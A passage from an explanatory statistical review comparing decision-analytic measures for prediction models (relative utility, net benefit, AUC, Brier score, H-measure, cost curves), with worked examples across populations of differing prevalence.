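| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.0060 |
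| 2.02 | 33.6% | 2% | 0.40 | 0.079 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 50% | 3.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The test is useful when k is between its two likelihood ratios, 0.25 and 4. Relative utility is highest at k = 1, where the threshold equals the prevalence, and its value there is TPR − FPR. At that threshold, dividing Peirce's second measure, the profit, by the maximum possible profit gives his first measure.

To get the gain in net benefit, we multiply relative utility by the largest possible gain, which is whichever is smaller of π and (1 − π) × t/(1 − t). The second quantity equals k × π, so

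gain = π × (the smaller of 1 and k) × relative utility

At the same k, the gain is therefore exactly proportional to prevalence, and every gain in the table is 20 times as large in A as in B.

In practice, doctors in A and B who offer the same treatment have the same threshold, not the same k. At a threshold of 10%, k is 0.44 in A and 11 in B, which is why the test is useful in one but not the other. We can calculate relative utility from the ROC curve only if we also know k.

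For a test with many possible cutoffs, the best one is where the slope of the ROC curve equals k, the same rule we derived from costs and benefits. Using the best cutoff each time, we can compare the exponential score with the yes/no test, which has the same AUC.

| | k | Relative utility of the yes/no test | Relative utility of the exponential score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold of 2% | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
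| A, threshold of 10% | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| B, threshold of 2% | 2.02 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| B, threshold of 10% | 11 | 0 | 0.21 |

The yes/no test is better when k is moderate, and the exponential score is better when k is high.

Relative utility can mislead about whether a test is worth doing. It is slightly higher in B at 2% than in A at 10%, although the gain in net benefit is only an eighth as large in B. To gain the equivalent of one detected case, doctors have to test 32 people in A (1/0.031) and about 250 in B. If the test is expensive or unpleasant, it may be worthwhile only in A.

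### Relative economic value in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters use the same measure under another name. David Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a decision-maker who can either pay a cost C to protect against bad weather or do nothing and suffer a loss L if it comes. A highway department, for example, can grit the roads or risk ice. This cost-loss model dates from the early twentieth century. *Skill and relative economic value of the ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (1998) describes how to apply it to forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

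Gritting an icy road saves L − C, while gritting a dry one wastes C. The threshold for gritting is therefore C/L. Relative economic value is

(expense without a forecast − expense with the forecast) / (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect forecast)

Someone without a forecast can still use the base rate to choose between always protecting and never protecting. Suppose C/L is above the base rate, so that never protecting is cheaper, with an average expense of πL. A perfect forecast reduces this to πC and so saves π(L − C). The actual forecast saves L − C for each hit and wastes C on each false alarm, for an average saving of π × TPR × (L − C) − (1 − π) × FPR × C. Dividing the second saving by the first gives

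value = TPR − FPR × [(1 − π)/π] × [C/(L − C)]

Since C/(L − C) is the odds of the threshold, this equals TPR − k × FPR, the formula for relative utility. The formulas also agree when C/L is below the base rate. Richardson notes that the value is highest when C/L equals the base rate. At that point it is TPR − FPR, which meteorologists call the Peirce skill score.

His examples show how much the value of one forecast can vary between users. A yes/no forecast of more than a millimeter of rain, five days ahead, gave people with a cost-loss ratio of about 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast. It was useless to anyone with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6. ECMWF advises users to rely on the base rate instead if the forecast's value to them is below 0. Forecasts that gave a probability of rain helped a much wider range of users, because each user could choose their own threshold.

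For rain of more than 20 millimeters in a day, which happened about 2% of the time, the highest value was about 0.6, but only people with low cost-loss ratios benefited much. Published estimates of real ratios include 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. At a base rate of 2%, these correspond to k values of 1.5 and 7, so the same forecast could be valuable to a raisin grower but not to a highway department.

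### What a relative utility of 1 means

Baker and colleagues describe relative utility as a measure of the potential for better prediction. Hoessly (2026), in *Interpreting Relative Utility for Probabilistic Predictions*, shows that the distance from a model's relative utility to 1 does not always measure how much a better model could add, even when every predicted risk is correct.

Suppose five patients each have a risk of 20%, a model predicts 20% for all of them, and one falls ill. At a threshold of 10%, following the model means treating all five. This is the same as the strategy of treating everyone, so the model's relative utility is 0. To score 1, a model would have to identify only the patient who later falls ill, which requires knowing the outcome in advance and not just the risk.

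Hoessly also proves that this result holds in large samples. If everyone has the same risk, above the threshold, and the model predicts it correctly, the model recommends treating everyone. Its relative utility is then 0 unless everyone falls ill or the observed event rate is below the threshold. As the sample grows, the observed rate gets closer to the true risk, so the probability that relative utility is 0 approaches 1. In the example, this probability is 67% with five patients and about 98% with 50.

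A model can have a relative utility of 1 even if its predicted risks are wrong. A model that gave the patient who fell ill a risk of 11% and the other four a risk of 9% would score 1, because relative utility depends only on which side of the threshold each risk falls.

The test in A has correct risks but a relative utility of only 0.35 at a threshold of 10%. The shortfall of 0.65 comes from the 400 cases that test negative and the 1,600 people without the disease who test positive. Recalculating the risks cannot fix these errors, because the risk given a positive result really is 50%. A second test that distinguished between people with the same result could fix some of the errors. Hoessly accepts that new predictors can reduce the gap. He objects to calling the upper limit "perfect prediction", which readers may take to mean perfectly accurate risks, but he does not consider the definition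 of relative utility wrong.

### The average distance from the threshold

Mean risk stratification, the average distance between a person's risk after the test and the prevalence, takes no account of the treatment threshold. Lee and Wu (2016), in *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves*, instead measure the average distance from the threshold, or "average deviation about the probability threshold" (ADAPT). Treating and not treating are equally good at the threshold, so the decision is clearer when a person's risk is far from it.

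Without a test, everyone's risk is π, so the average deviation from t is |π − t|. A perfect test moves every risk to 0 or 100%, so the average deviation becomes π(1 − t) + (1 − π)t.

| | A, threshold of 10% | B, threshold of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average deviation without a test | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| With the yes/no test | 0.156 | 0.0178 |
| With a perfect test | 0.260 | 0.0296 |
| Share of the possible increase | 0.35 | 0.40 |

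The last row is relative utility again. For calibrated risks, the test increases the average deviation by 2(1 − t) times its gain in net benefit. If the threshold is not between the two possible risks after the test, the average deviation does not increase. In A at 5%, for example, the average deviation is 0.15 with or without the test.

When the threshold equals the prevalence, the average deviation equals mean risk stratification for a yes/no test and total gain for a score. Mean risk stratification can therefore serve as a decision measure, but only for people whose threshold equals the prevalence. Lee and Wu suggest using this threshold when patients only want to know their risk and no treatment depends on it.

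Lee and Wu calculated the index for Hanley and McNeil's CT data, with a prevalence of 10% and a threshold of 20%. The average deviation was 0.191, compared with 0.10 without the images and 0.26 for a perfect test. They describe this as roughly half of perfect performance. The gain from the images is 57% of the gain from a perfect test, and the formula for relative utility gives the same figure if only a rating of 5 counts as positive.

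In another example, two imaginary tests for breast cancer both have an AUC of 0.83, but one is better at confirming cancer and the other at ruling it out. If detecting a cancer is worth 50 times as much as avoiding a false positive, the risk threshold for acting is about 2%. The confirming test is then better for screening a population with a prevalence below 2%, where the default is not to act, and the ruling-out test is better in a clinic with a prevalence above 2%, where the default is to act.

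Lee and Wu also returned to the gray-zone marker from their earlier simulation, which had clearly improved the Pietra index. Prevalence in the simulation was about 40%. The marker was the best addition to the model at thresholds below about 50%, but at higher thresholds adding it made the model worse. Extra information cannot make decisions worse on average if people use it correctly, so the fitted model probably estimated high risks inaccurately.

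### Childhood anemia in 16 countries

*Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models* (Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues, 2026) reports both discrimination and net benefit in populations with different prevalences. Its four types of model predict anemia in 68,856 young children from 16 countries, using age, growth, recent illness, household wealth and similar information.

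When the models were trained and tested in the same country, AUC was highest in Armenia and Guatemala, at 0.72 to 0.76, and lowest in Liberia and Sierra Leone, at 0.53 to 0.67. Net benefit stayed positive over a wide range of thresholds in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Mali and Gambia, where anemia is common, but fell toward 0 at lower thresholds in Armenia and Jordan, where anemia is less common. Armenia thus had one of the highest AUCs but one of the narrowest ranges of positive net benefit. Within a country, both measures differed little between models.

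Some of this contrast would appear even if the models were useless. Treating every child has a positive net benefit at any threshold below the prevalence, so the range would extend to 60% in a country where 60% of children have anemia and to 15% where 15% do. To find out where a model helps most, researchers have to compare it with the better of two defaults, treating every child or treating none. The models did better than treating every child except at low thresholds, but Brima and colleagues do not report the size of the gain in each country.

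The range of thresholds at which a model beats both defaults also tends to be narrower when a condition is rare. In the running example, the range is 44 percentage points wide in A and less than 4 in B, although k runs from 0.25 to 4 in both.

The study cannot isolate the effect of prevalence, because the countries differ in many other ways. Malaria and inherited blood disorders cause some of the anemia in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and the surveys did not record either. The surveys took place between 2008 and 2024, and the quality of the measurements may have varied. The Armenian sample had only 1,313 children, so its AUC is uncertain and its predicted risks were poorly calibrated in places. Poor calibration can reduce net benefit at any prevalence.

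## Averaging over thresholds, and where the measures disagree

A decision curve shows net benefit at every threshold, and the curves of two models can cross. In population B, the yes/no test has the higher net benefit at a threshold of 2%, but the exponential score does at 10%. If some doctors use one threshold and some the other, which test is better overall depends on how much each group counts. The same problem arises when a test is meant for several populations with different prevalences. Any single score for many users therefore needs weights over thresholds, prevalences or both. AUC and the Brier score contain such weights, although the people who report these measures rarely choose the weights.

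To compare the weights, we need a common measure of harm. Suppose a false positive costs t and a missed case costs 1 − t, so that their ratio is the one the threshold implies. The average loss per person is then

loss(t) = t × (1 − π) × FPR + (1 − t) × π × (1 − TPR)

For the yes/no test in A at a threshold of 10%, this is 0.016 + 0.036 = 0.052.

### The thresholds and prevalences behind AUC

In 2009 the statistician David Hand showed that the AUC of a well-calibrated model is a rescaled average of this loss:

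AUC = 1 − average loss / [2π(1 − π)]

The thresholds in the average are the model's own predicted risks, each weighted by the share of people who have it.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and their weights | 5.9% (68%), 50% (32%) | 0.25% (79.4%), 3.9% (20.6%) |
| Loss at each threshold | 0.047, 0.100 | 0.0025, 0.0096 |
| Average loss | 0.064 | 0.0040 |
| 2π(1 − π) | 0.32 | 0.0198 |
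| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Hand objected that the model then determines how bad a missed case is compared with a false positive. Two models for the same disease get different weights, even if the same doctors would use both. The weights are especially odd for the yes/no test, because at these thresholds it is exactly as good as treating everyone or treating no one.

In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues prove that AUC is also an average of accuracy over a range of prevalences, assuming label shift and a calibrated model. We first recalculate everyone's risk for a population in which half the people have the disease. We then pick a person at random from that population, call their risk s, and update all the risks to a prevalence of 1 − s. Finally, we count risks of 50% or more as positive and calculate the accuracy. The average accuracy over many such picks is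 the AUC.

At 50% prevalence, the yes/no test gives half the people a risk of 80% and half a risk of 20%. Its AUC is therefore the average of its accuracy at prevalences of 20% and 80%. The accuracy is 0.80 at both, so the AUC is 0.80. The published theorem also halves the average, which would give 0.40 and must be a mistake. For the exponential score, which has the same AUC, the prevalences run from almost 0 to 80%, and half the weight falls on prevalences above 60%. Neither set of weights would suit a health official choosing a test for population B.

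AUC makes more sense when treatment is rationed. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends it when a clinic can treat only a fixed number of people and that number varies or is unknown. The clinic then needs to rank patients well by risk, whatever their absolute risks are. If doctors can decide about each patient separately, the *Critique* recommends the Brier score or the logarithmic score instead.

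### Equal weights in the Brier score

The Brier score gives every threshold from 0 to 100% the same weight:

Brier score = 2 × average of loss(t) over all thresholds

The average loss of the yes/no test in A is 0.0588, and doubling it gives the Brier score of 0.1176 from earlier. (The *Critique* omits the 2 from its statement of this theorem, but the 2 appears in the proof.)

Weighting all thresholds equally gives most of the influence to thresholds that few doctors would use for a rare disease. In B, about 95% of the Brier score comes from thresholds above 3.9%, where the test changes nobody's treatment. In A, 45% of the score comes from thresholds where the test is no better than a default.

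The logarithmic score gives threshold t a weight of 1/[t(1 − t)], which spreads the weight evenly over log-odds. Thresholds from 1% to 10% count as much as thresholds from 50% to 92%. In the Brier score, the second range counts more than four times as much as the first. The logarithmic score therefore suits decisions in which one error is far worse than the other, but it still includes thresholds that no doctor would use.

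### The H-measure

Hand's remedy was to choose the weights before looking at any model. The H-measure is

H = 1 − weighted average loss of the model / weighted average loss of the better default

where the better default at each threshold is treating everyone or treating no one. Both averages use the same weights, so a useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Hand assumed the best possible cutoff at every threshold, so H does not count calibration errors.

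Hand suggested weights proportional to t(1 − t), which peak at a threshold of 50% and fall to 0 at thresholds of 0% and 100%. In 2014 Hand and Christoforos Anagnostopoulos proposed a different standard for unbalanced data, with weights proportional to t^π × (1 − t)^(1 − π), which peak where the threshold equals the prevalence. If all thresholds have equal weight and the risks are calibrated, the formula gives the scaled Brier score.

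| Weights | H in population A | H in population B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (scaled Brier score) | 0.265 | 0.022 |
| Hand, 2009 | 0.25 | 0.002 |
| Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2014 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

Fixed weights make two models comparable on the same data, but someone still has to choose the weights. The 2009 weights count thresholds of 1% or 2% very little, although the test is useful at those thresholds in B. The 2014 weights count them more, but they change with prevalence, so they treat a missed case as relatively worse where the disease is rarer. Smits made the same objection to Youden's index.

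The *Critique* also considers these weights hard to set in practice, because a doctor would have to specify how concentrated they should be. Doctors can more easily name the lowest and highest thresholds they consider reasonable.

### A sensitive test against a specific one

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) gave the best-known example of the Brier score and net benefit disagreeing, in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*. They imagined a disease that is fatal if missed but easily cured by a fairly harmless treatment. Its prevalence is 20%, and doctors can choose between two tests, each with an AUC of 0.725.

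| | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 50% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 50% |
| Brier score, with predictions of 0 and 1 | 0.140 | 0.410 |
| Brier score, with risks based on predictive values | 0.117 | 0.139 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 5% | 0.098 | 0.169 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.096 | 0.146 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The specific test has the lower, and therefore better, result on both versions of the Brier score, but the sensitive test has the higher net benefit at thresholds of 5% and 10%. Because the disease is so dangerous and the treatment so mild, the sensitive test is clearly the better choice.

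The loss formula explains the disagreement. At threshold t, the loss per person is 0.01 + 0.39t for the sensitive test and 0.10 − 0.06t for the specific test. The sensitive test is therefore better below t = 20%, where the two losses are equal, and the specific test is better above it. The Brier score favors the specific test because it averages over all thresholds, four-fifths of which are above 20%.

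The table slightly exaggerates the sensitive test's advantage in net benefit. With the specific test, a patient who tests negative still has a risk of 11.6%, so doctors with a threshold of 5% or 10% should treat everyone. Treating everyone would give a net benefit of 0.158 at the 5% threshold and 0.111 at 10%, both still below the sensitive test's.

Assel and colleagues found similar problems with models that estimate risk. One model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at a 5% threshold (0.158 against 0.148). They have used the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building models, but they object to using it to choose a test for doctors to adopt.

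### Averaging over the relevant thresholds only

The *Critique* replies that the fault lies in the range of thresholds rather than in averaging. If reasonable thresholds for this disease run from 5% to 20%, the average should cover only those. Flores and colleagues show that this takes little extra calculation. For a range from a to b:

1. Replace every predicted risk below a with a, and every risk above b with b.
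2. Calculate the mean squared error of these restricted predictions.
3. Do the same for a perfect model, whose predictions are b for everyone with the disease and a for everyone else, and subtract its error.
4. Divide by b − a.

The result is twice the average loss between a and b. With predictions of 0 and 1, a missed case in the example adds 0.95² − 0.80² = 0.2625 to the squared error, and a false positive adds 0.20² − 0.05² = 0.0375. A missed case counts seven times as much as a false positive, which corresponds to a threshold of 12.5%, the middle of the range. The sensitive test scores 0.1175 and the specific test 0.185, so the sensitive test now does better. If doctors use predictive values instead of 0 and 1, the specific test improves to 0.16 but still does worse than the sensitive test.

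The *Critique* also repeats Assel's comparison using simulated risk models and finds that the restricted score ranks them in almost the same order as net benefit at a 5% threshold. These results are less reliable because the model labeled "well calibrated" has a worse ordinary Brier score than one that underestimates risk, although correct risks must score best among models that use the same information.

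Restricting the range of thresholds can also change which model scores better on real data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women at high risk of breast cancer, but recommended risk thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning model and a second version designed for decisions at a 2% threshold. The second version had a much worse ordinary Brier score (0.0415 against 0.0263) but a better score over thresholds from 1.66% to 3% (0.000545 against 0.000662). Small changes to the range did not alter the ranking.

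Assel and colleagues could answer that a doctor who knows the threshold doesn't need an average, and the *Critique* agrees. The restricted score is for cases where the threshold is uncertain or varies between patients. It still weights every threshold in the range equally, so when two curves cross within that range, the choice of endpoints can determine which one scores better.

### Cost curves and Brier curves

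Engineers and computer scientists plot performance at different thresholds on a cost curve. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the decision curve. The paper's version plots twice the loss against the threshold, and each point on a ROC curve becomes a straight line. The line for Assel's sensitive test rises from 0.02 to 0.80, and the line for the specific test falls from 0.20 to 0.08. The lines cross at a threshold of 20%, and the areas under them are the tests' Brier scores, 0.41 and 0.14.

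Each cutoff of a test gives a line. The test's cost curve follows the lowest line at each threshold, so it shows the loss with the best possible cutoff. The Brier curve shows the loss when doctors compare the predicted risks with their threshold. The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, and the area between the two curves is the part of that score due to poor calibration.

For the doctors in B who use uncorrected risks from A, the area under the Brier curve is 0.056, of which 0.046 lies above the cost curve. At a threshold of 10%, the Brier curve is at 0.043, compared with 0.018 for corrected risks.

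Millard and colleagues show that a decision curve and a Brier curve contain the same information at any one threshold:

net benefit = π − Brier curve / [2(1 − t)]

In B at 10%, 0.010 − 0.0432/1.8 gives −0.014, the net benefit we found earlier for the uncorrected risks. They also suggest adding a line to decision curves that shows the net benefit each model could reach with the best cutoffs, so readers can see how much recalibration would help.

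The two curves can disagree when someone averages over thresholds, because they assign different costs to the errors.

| Threshold | Decision curve: cost of a missed case and of a false positive | Brier curve: cost of a missed case and of a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 and 0.11 | 1.8 and 0.2 |
| 50% | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 90% | 1 and 9 | 0.2 and 1.8 |

A decision curve fixes the loss from a missed case at 1, while a Brier curve fixes the combined losses from a missed case and a false positive at 2, so averaging the curves over thresholds can give different results. Suppose we use Assel's two tests to treat only people who test positive, and average over thresholds from 5% to 35%. The tests' Brier curves have exactly the same average height, but the specific test's average net benefit is 0.005 higher because net benefit gives more weight to the higher thresholds, where that test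 is better.

The right costs depend on why thresholds differ. The *Critique* considers patients who agree about how bad the untreated disease is but differ in how much they mind the side effects of treatment. A patient with the disease who minds the side effects more gains less from treatment, so the cost of missing their case is lower. The sum of the two costs then stays constant, as in a Brier curve.

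Millard and colleagues consider thresholds that differ because the treatments differ. For preventing heart disease, a statin combined with lifestyle changes has a higher threshold than lifestyle changes alone, because it is more expensive and can have side effects. It also prevents more disease, so the sum of the two costs is not constant. For osteoporosis, the drug teriparatide is more effective and more expensive than the usual bisphosphonates. The decision curve's fixed cost for a missed case would be right only if the extra benefit exactly offset the extra expense. Millard and colleagues advise researchers to work out the costs for their own setting before combining thresholds.

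### The area under the net benefit curve

Some researchers nevertheless average net benefit itself. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, calculate the area under the net benefit curve by adding up strips between chosen thresholds:

area = sum of (width of strip × net benefit at its lower threshold)

They use this area to train a model, not just to evaluate one. With data on 150,000 borrowers and thresholds from 0 to 90% in steps of 10%, their method produced a scorecard with five items. Borrowers get 9 points for any previous late payment, for instance, and lose 2 for being 52 or older. The risk of serious delinquency is 2.8% for those with 9 points or fewer and 14% for those with 10 to 14 points. A lender with a threshold of 10% would therefore look more closely at anyone with 10 points or more.

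Chi and Birbil prove that a large area guarantees a certain minimum AUC if both are calculated on the same thresholds, but that a high AUC does not guarantee a large area. For example, the uncorrected risks in B have an AUC of 0.80, but their average net benefit between thresholds of 6% and 20% is −0.022, which is worse than treating no one.

Decision curve analysts usually avoid the area under the decision curve. Millard and colleagues say it has no meaningful interpretation because net benefit can be positive or negative. Net benefit also has no lower limit as the threshold approaches 100%. A false positive at a threshold of 90% lowers net benefit 81 times as much as one at 10%, so a few mistakes at high thresholds can outweigh all the results at the thresholds doctors use. Restricting the range of thresholds solves most of this problem, but the average still assumes that finding a case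 is worth the same at every threshold.

### When the prevalence is uncertain

Sometimes doctors know the threshold but will use a test in populations with different prevalences. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues propose a bounded logarithmic score, which averages net benefit over prevalences from a to b under label shift. They weight prevalences evenly on the log-odds scale, so the midpoint of a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 is about 1 in 1,000.

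The calculation starts from each person's switching point, p*, the prevalence at which their risk reaches the threshold. By Bayes' rule,

odds of p* = odds of t / likelihood ratio of the person's result

If p* lies outside the range, we move it to the nearer end. Doctors treat the person when prevalence is above p* and not when it is below.

Even weighting on the log-odds scale means giving prevalence π a weight of 1/[π(1 − π)]. People with the disease make up a share π of the population, which leaves a weight of 1/(1 − π). Adding this up from p* to b, where a person with the disease gets treatment, gives

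ln[(1 − p*) / (1 − b)]

People without the disease make up a share 1 − π, which leaves a weight of 1/π. Flores and colleagues credit each correctly untreated person with t/(1 − t). Adding this up from a to p* gives

t/(1 − t) × ln(p* / a)

We compute the score by adding the average of the first expression over people with the disease to the average of the second over people without it, then dividing the sum by the log-odds of b minus the log-odds of a. The published formula has an extra factor of 2. For ordinary net benefit, which subtracts false positives instead of crediting true negatives, we replace the second expression with −t/(1 − t) × ln(b / p*).

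Suppose doctors use the yes/no test with a threshold of 10% at prevalences from 1% to 20%. The switching points are the limits we found earlier for this threshold, 2.7% for people who test positive and 31% for people who test negative. We lower the second to 20% because the range ends there. The test scores 0.139 with true negatives credited and 0.035 as ordinary net benefit. In ordinary net benefit, treating no one scores 0, treating everyone scores −0.037, and choosing the better of these two defaults at each prevalence scores 0.013. The test therefore adds 0.022, or 220 detected cases per 10,000 people.

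These figures assume that every clinic knows its own prevalence and adjusts its risk estimates to match. Only the person evaluating the test beforehand is uncertain about the prevalence. If the clinics do not know it either, they will make worse decisions than the score indicates.

Flores and colleagues tested the score on predictions of death in intensive care, using a public sample of American hospital data. AUC and accuracy were both higher for African American patients than for white patients, but the bounded score was lower. The model ranked risk better among African American patients but was badly calibrated for them, and the score measured both effects in the same units. But the sample was too small to show a real difference between the groups, and in the full data the model performed about equally well for both.

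### When the measures must agree

In one population at one threshold, net benefit, relative utility and expected utility always rank models in the same order, from lowest loss to highest. This is because each measure equals a constant minus a positive multiple of the loss, and the constant and the multiple depend only on prevalence, the threshold and the value of treatment. At a threshold of 10% in population A, for example, all three rank the yes/no test above the exponential score.

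| | Yes/no test | Exponential score |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.052 | 0.069 |
| Brier curve | 0.104 | 0.137 |
| Net benefit | 0.142 | 0.124 |
| Relative utility | 0.35 | 0.14 |

If one model has a lower loss than another at every threshold in a range, its weighted average loss over that range is also lower, whatever fixed weights are used. Changing the weights can change the ranking of two models only if their loss curves cross.

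Precision, sensitivity and net benefit must also rank models the same way when a clinic can treat exactly K people. If a model finds TP cases among those K people, it has K − TP false positives, and the number of cases it misses is the total in the population minus TP. Both errors fall as TP rises, so the model that finds the most cases has the lowest total loss and scores highest on all three measures.

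When we compare populations, however, the two measures can disagree. As with A and B, relative utility can be higher in one population while the gain in net benefit is higher in the other.

### The 2025 guidance

In 2025 Ben Van Calster and colleagues published guidance in *The Lancet Digital Health* on measures for AI models that support medical decisions. They ask whether a measure is proper, meaning that correct risks give the best expected score. They also check that it either describes statistical performance alone or properly accounts for the consequences of errors.

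They recommend reporting AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks of people with and without the outcome. They advise against measures such as accuracy and F1, which are improper at most of the thresholds doctors use. F1 also fails their other criterion.

A model with wrong risks can score better on an improper measure than a model with correct risks. In B, suppose a model understated every risk so much that doctors with a threshold of 2% treated no one. It would have a higher accuracy than a model with correct risks, but a lower net benefit.

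Accuracy is still popular. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes/no predictions at two of them, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers. At the third, which specializes in health, AUC was the most common.
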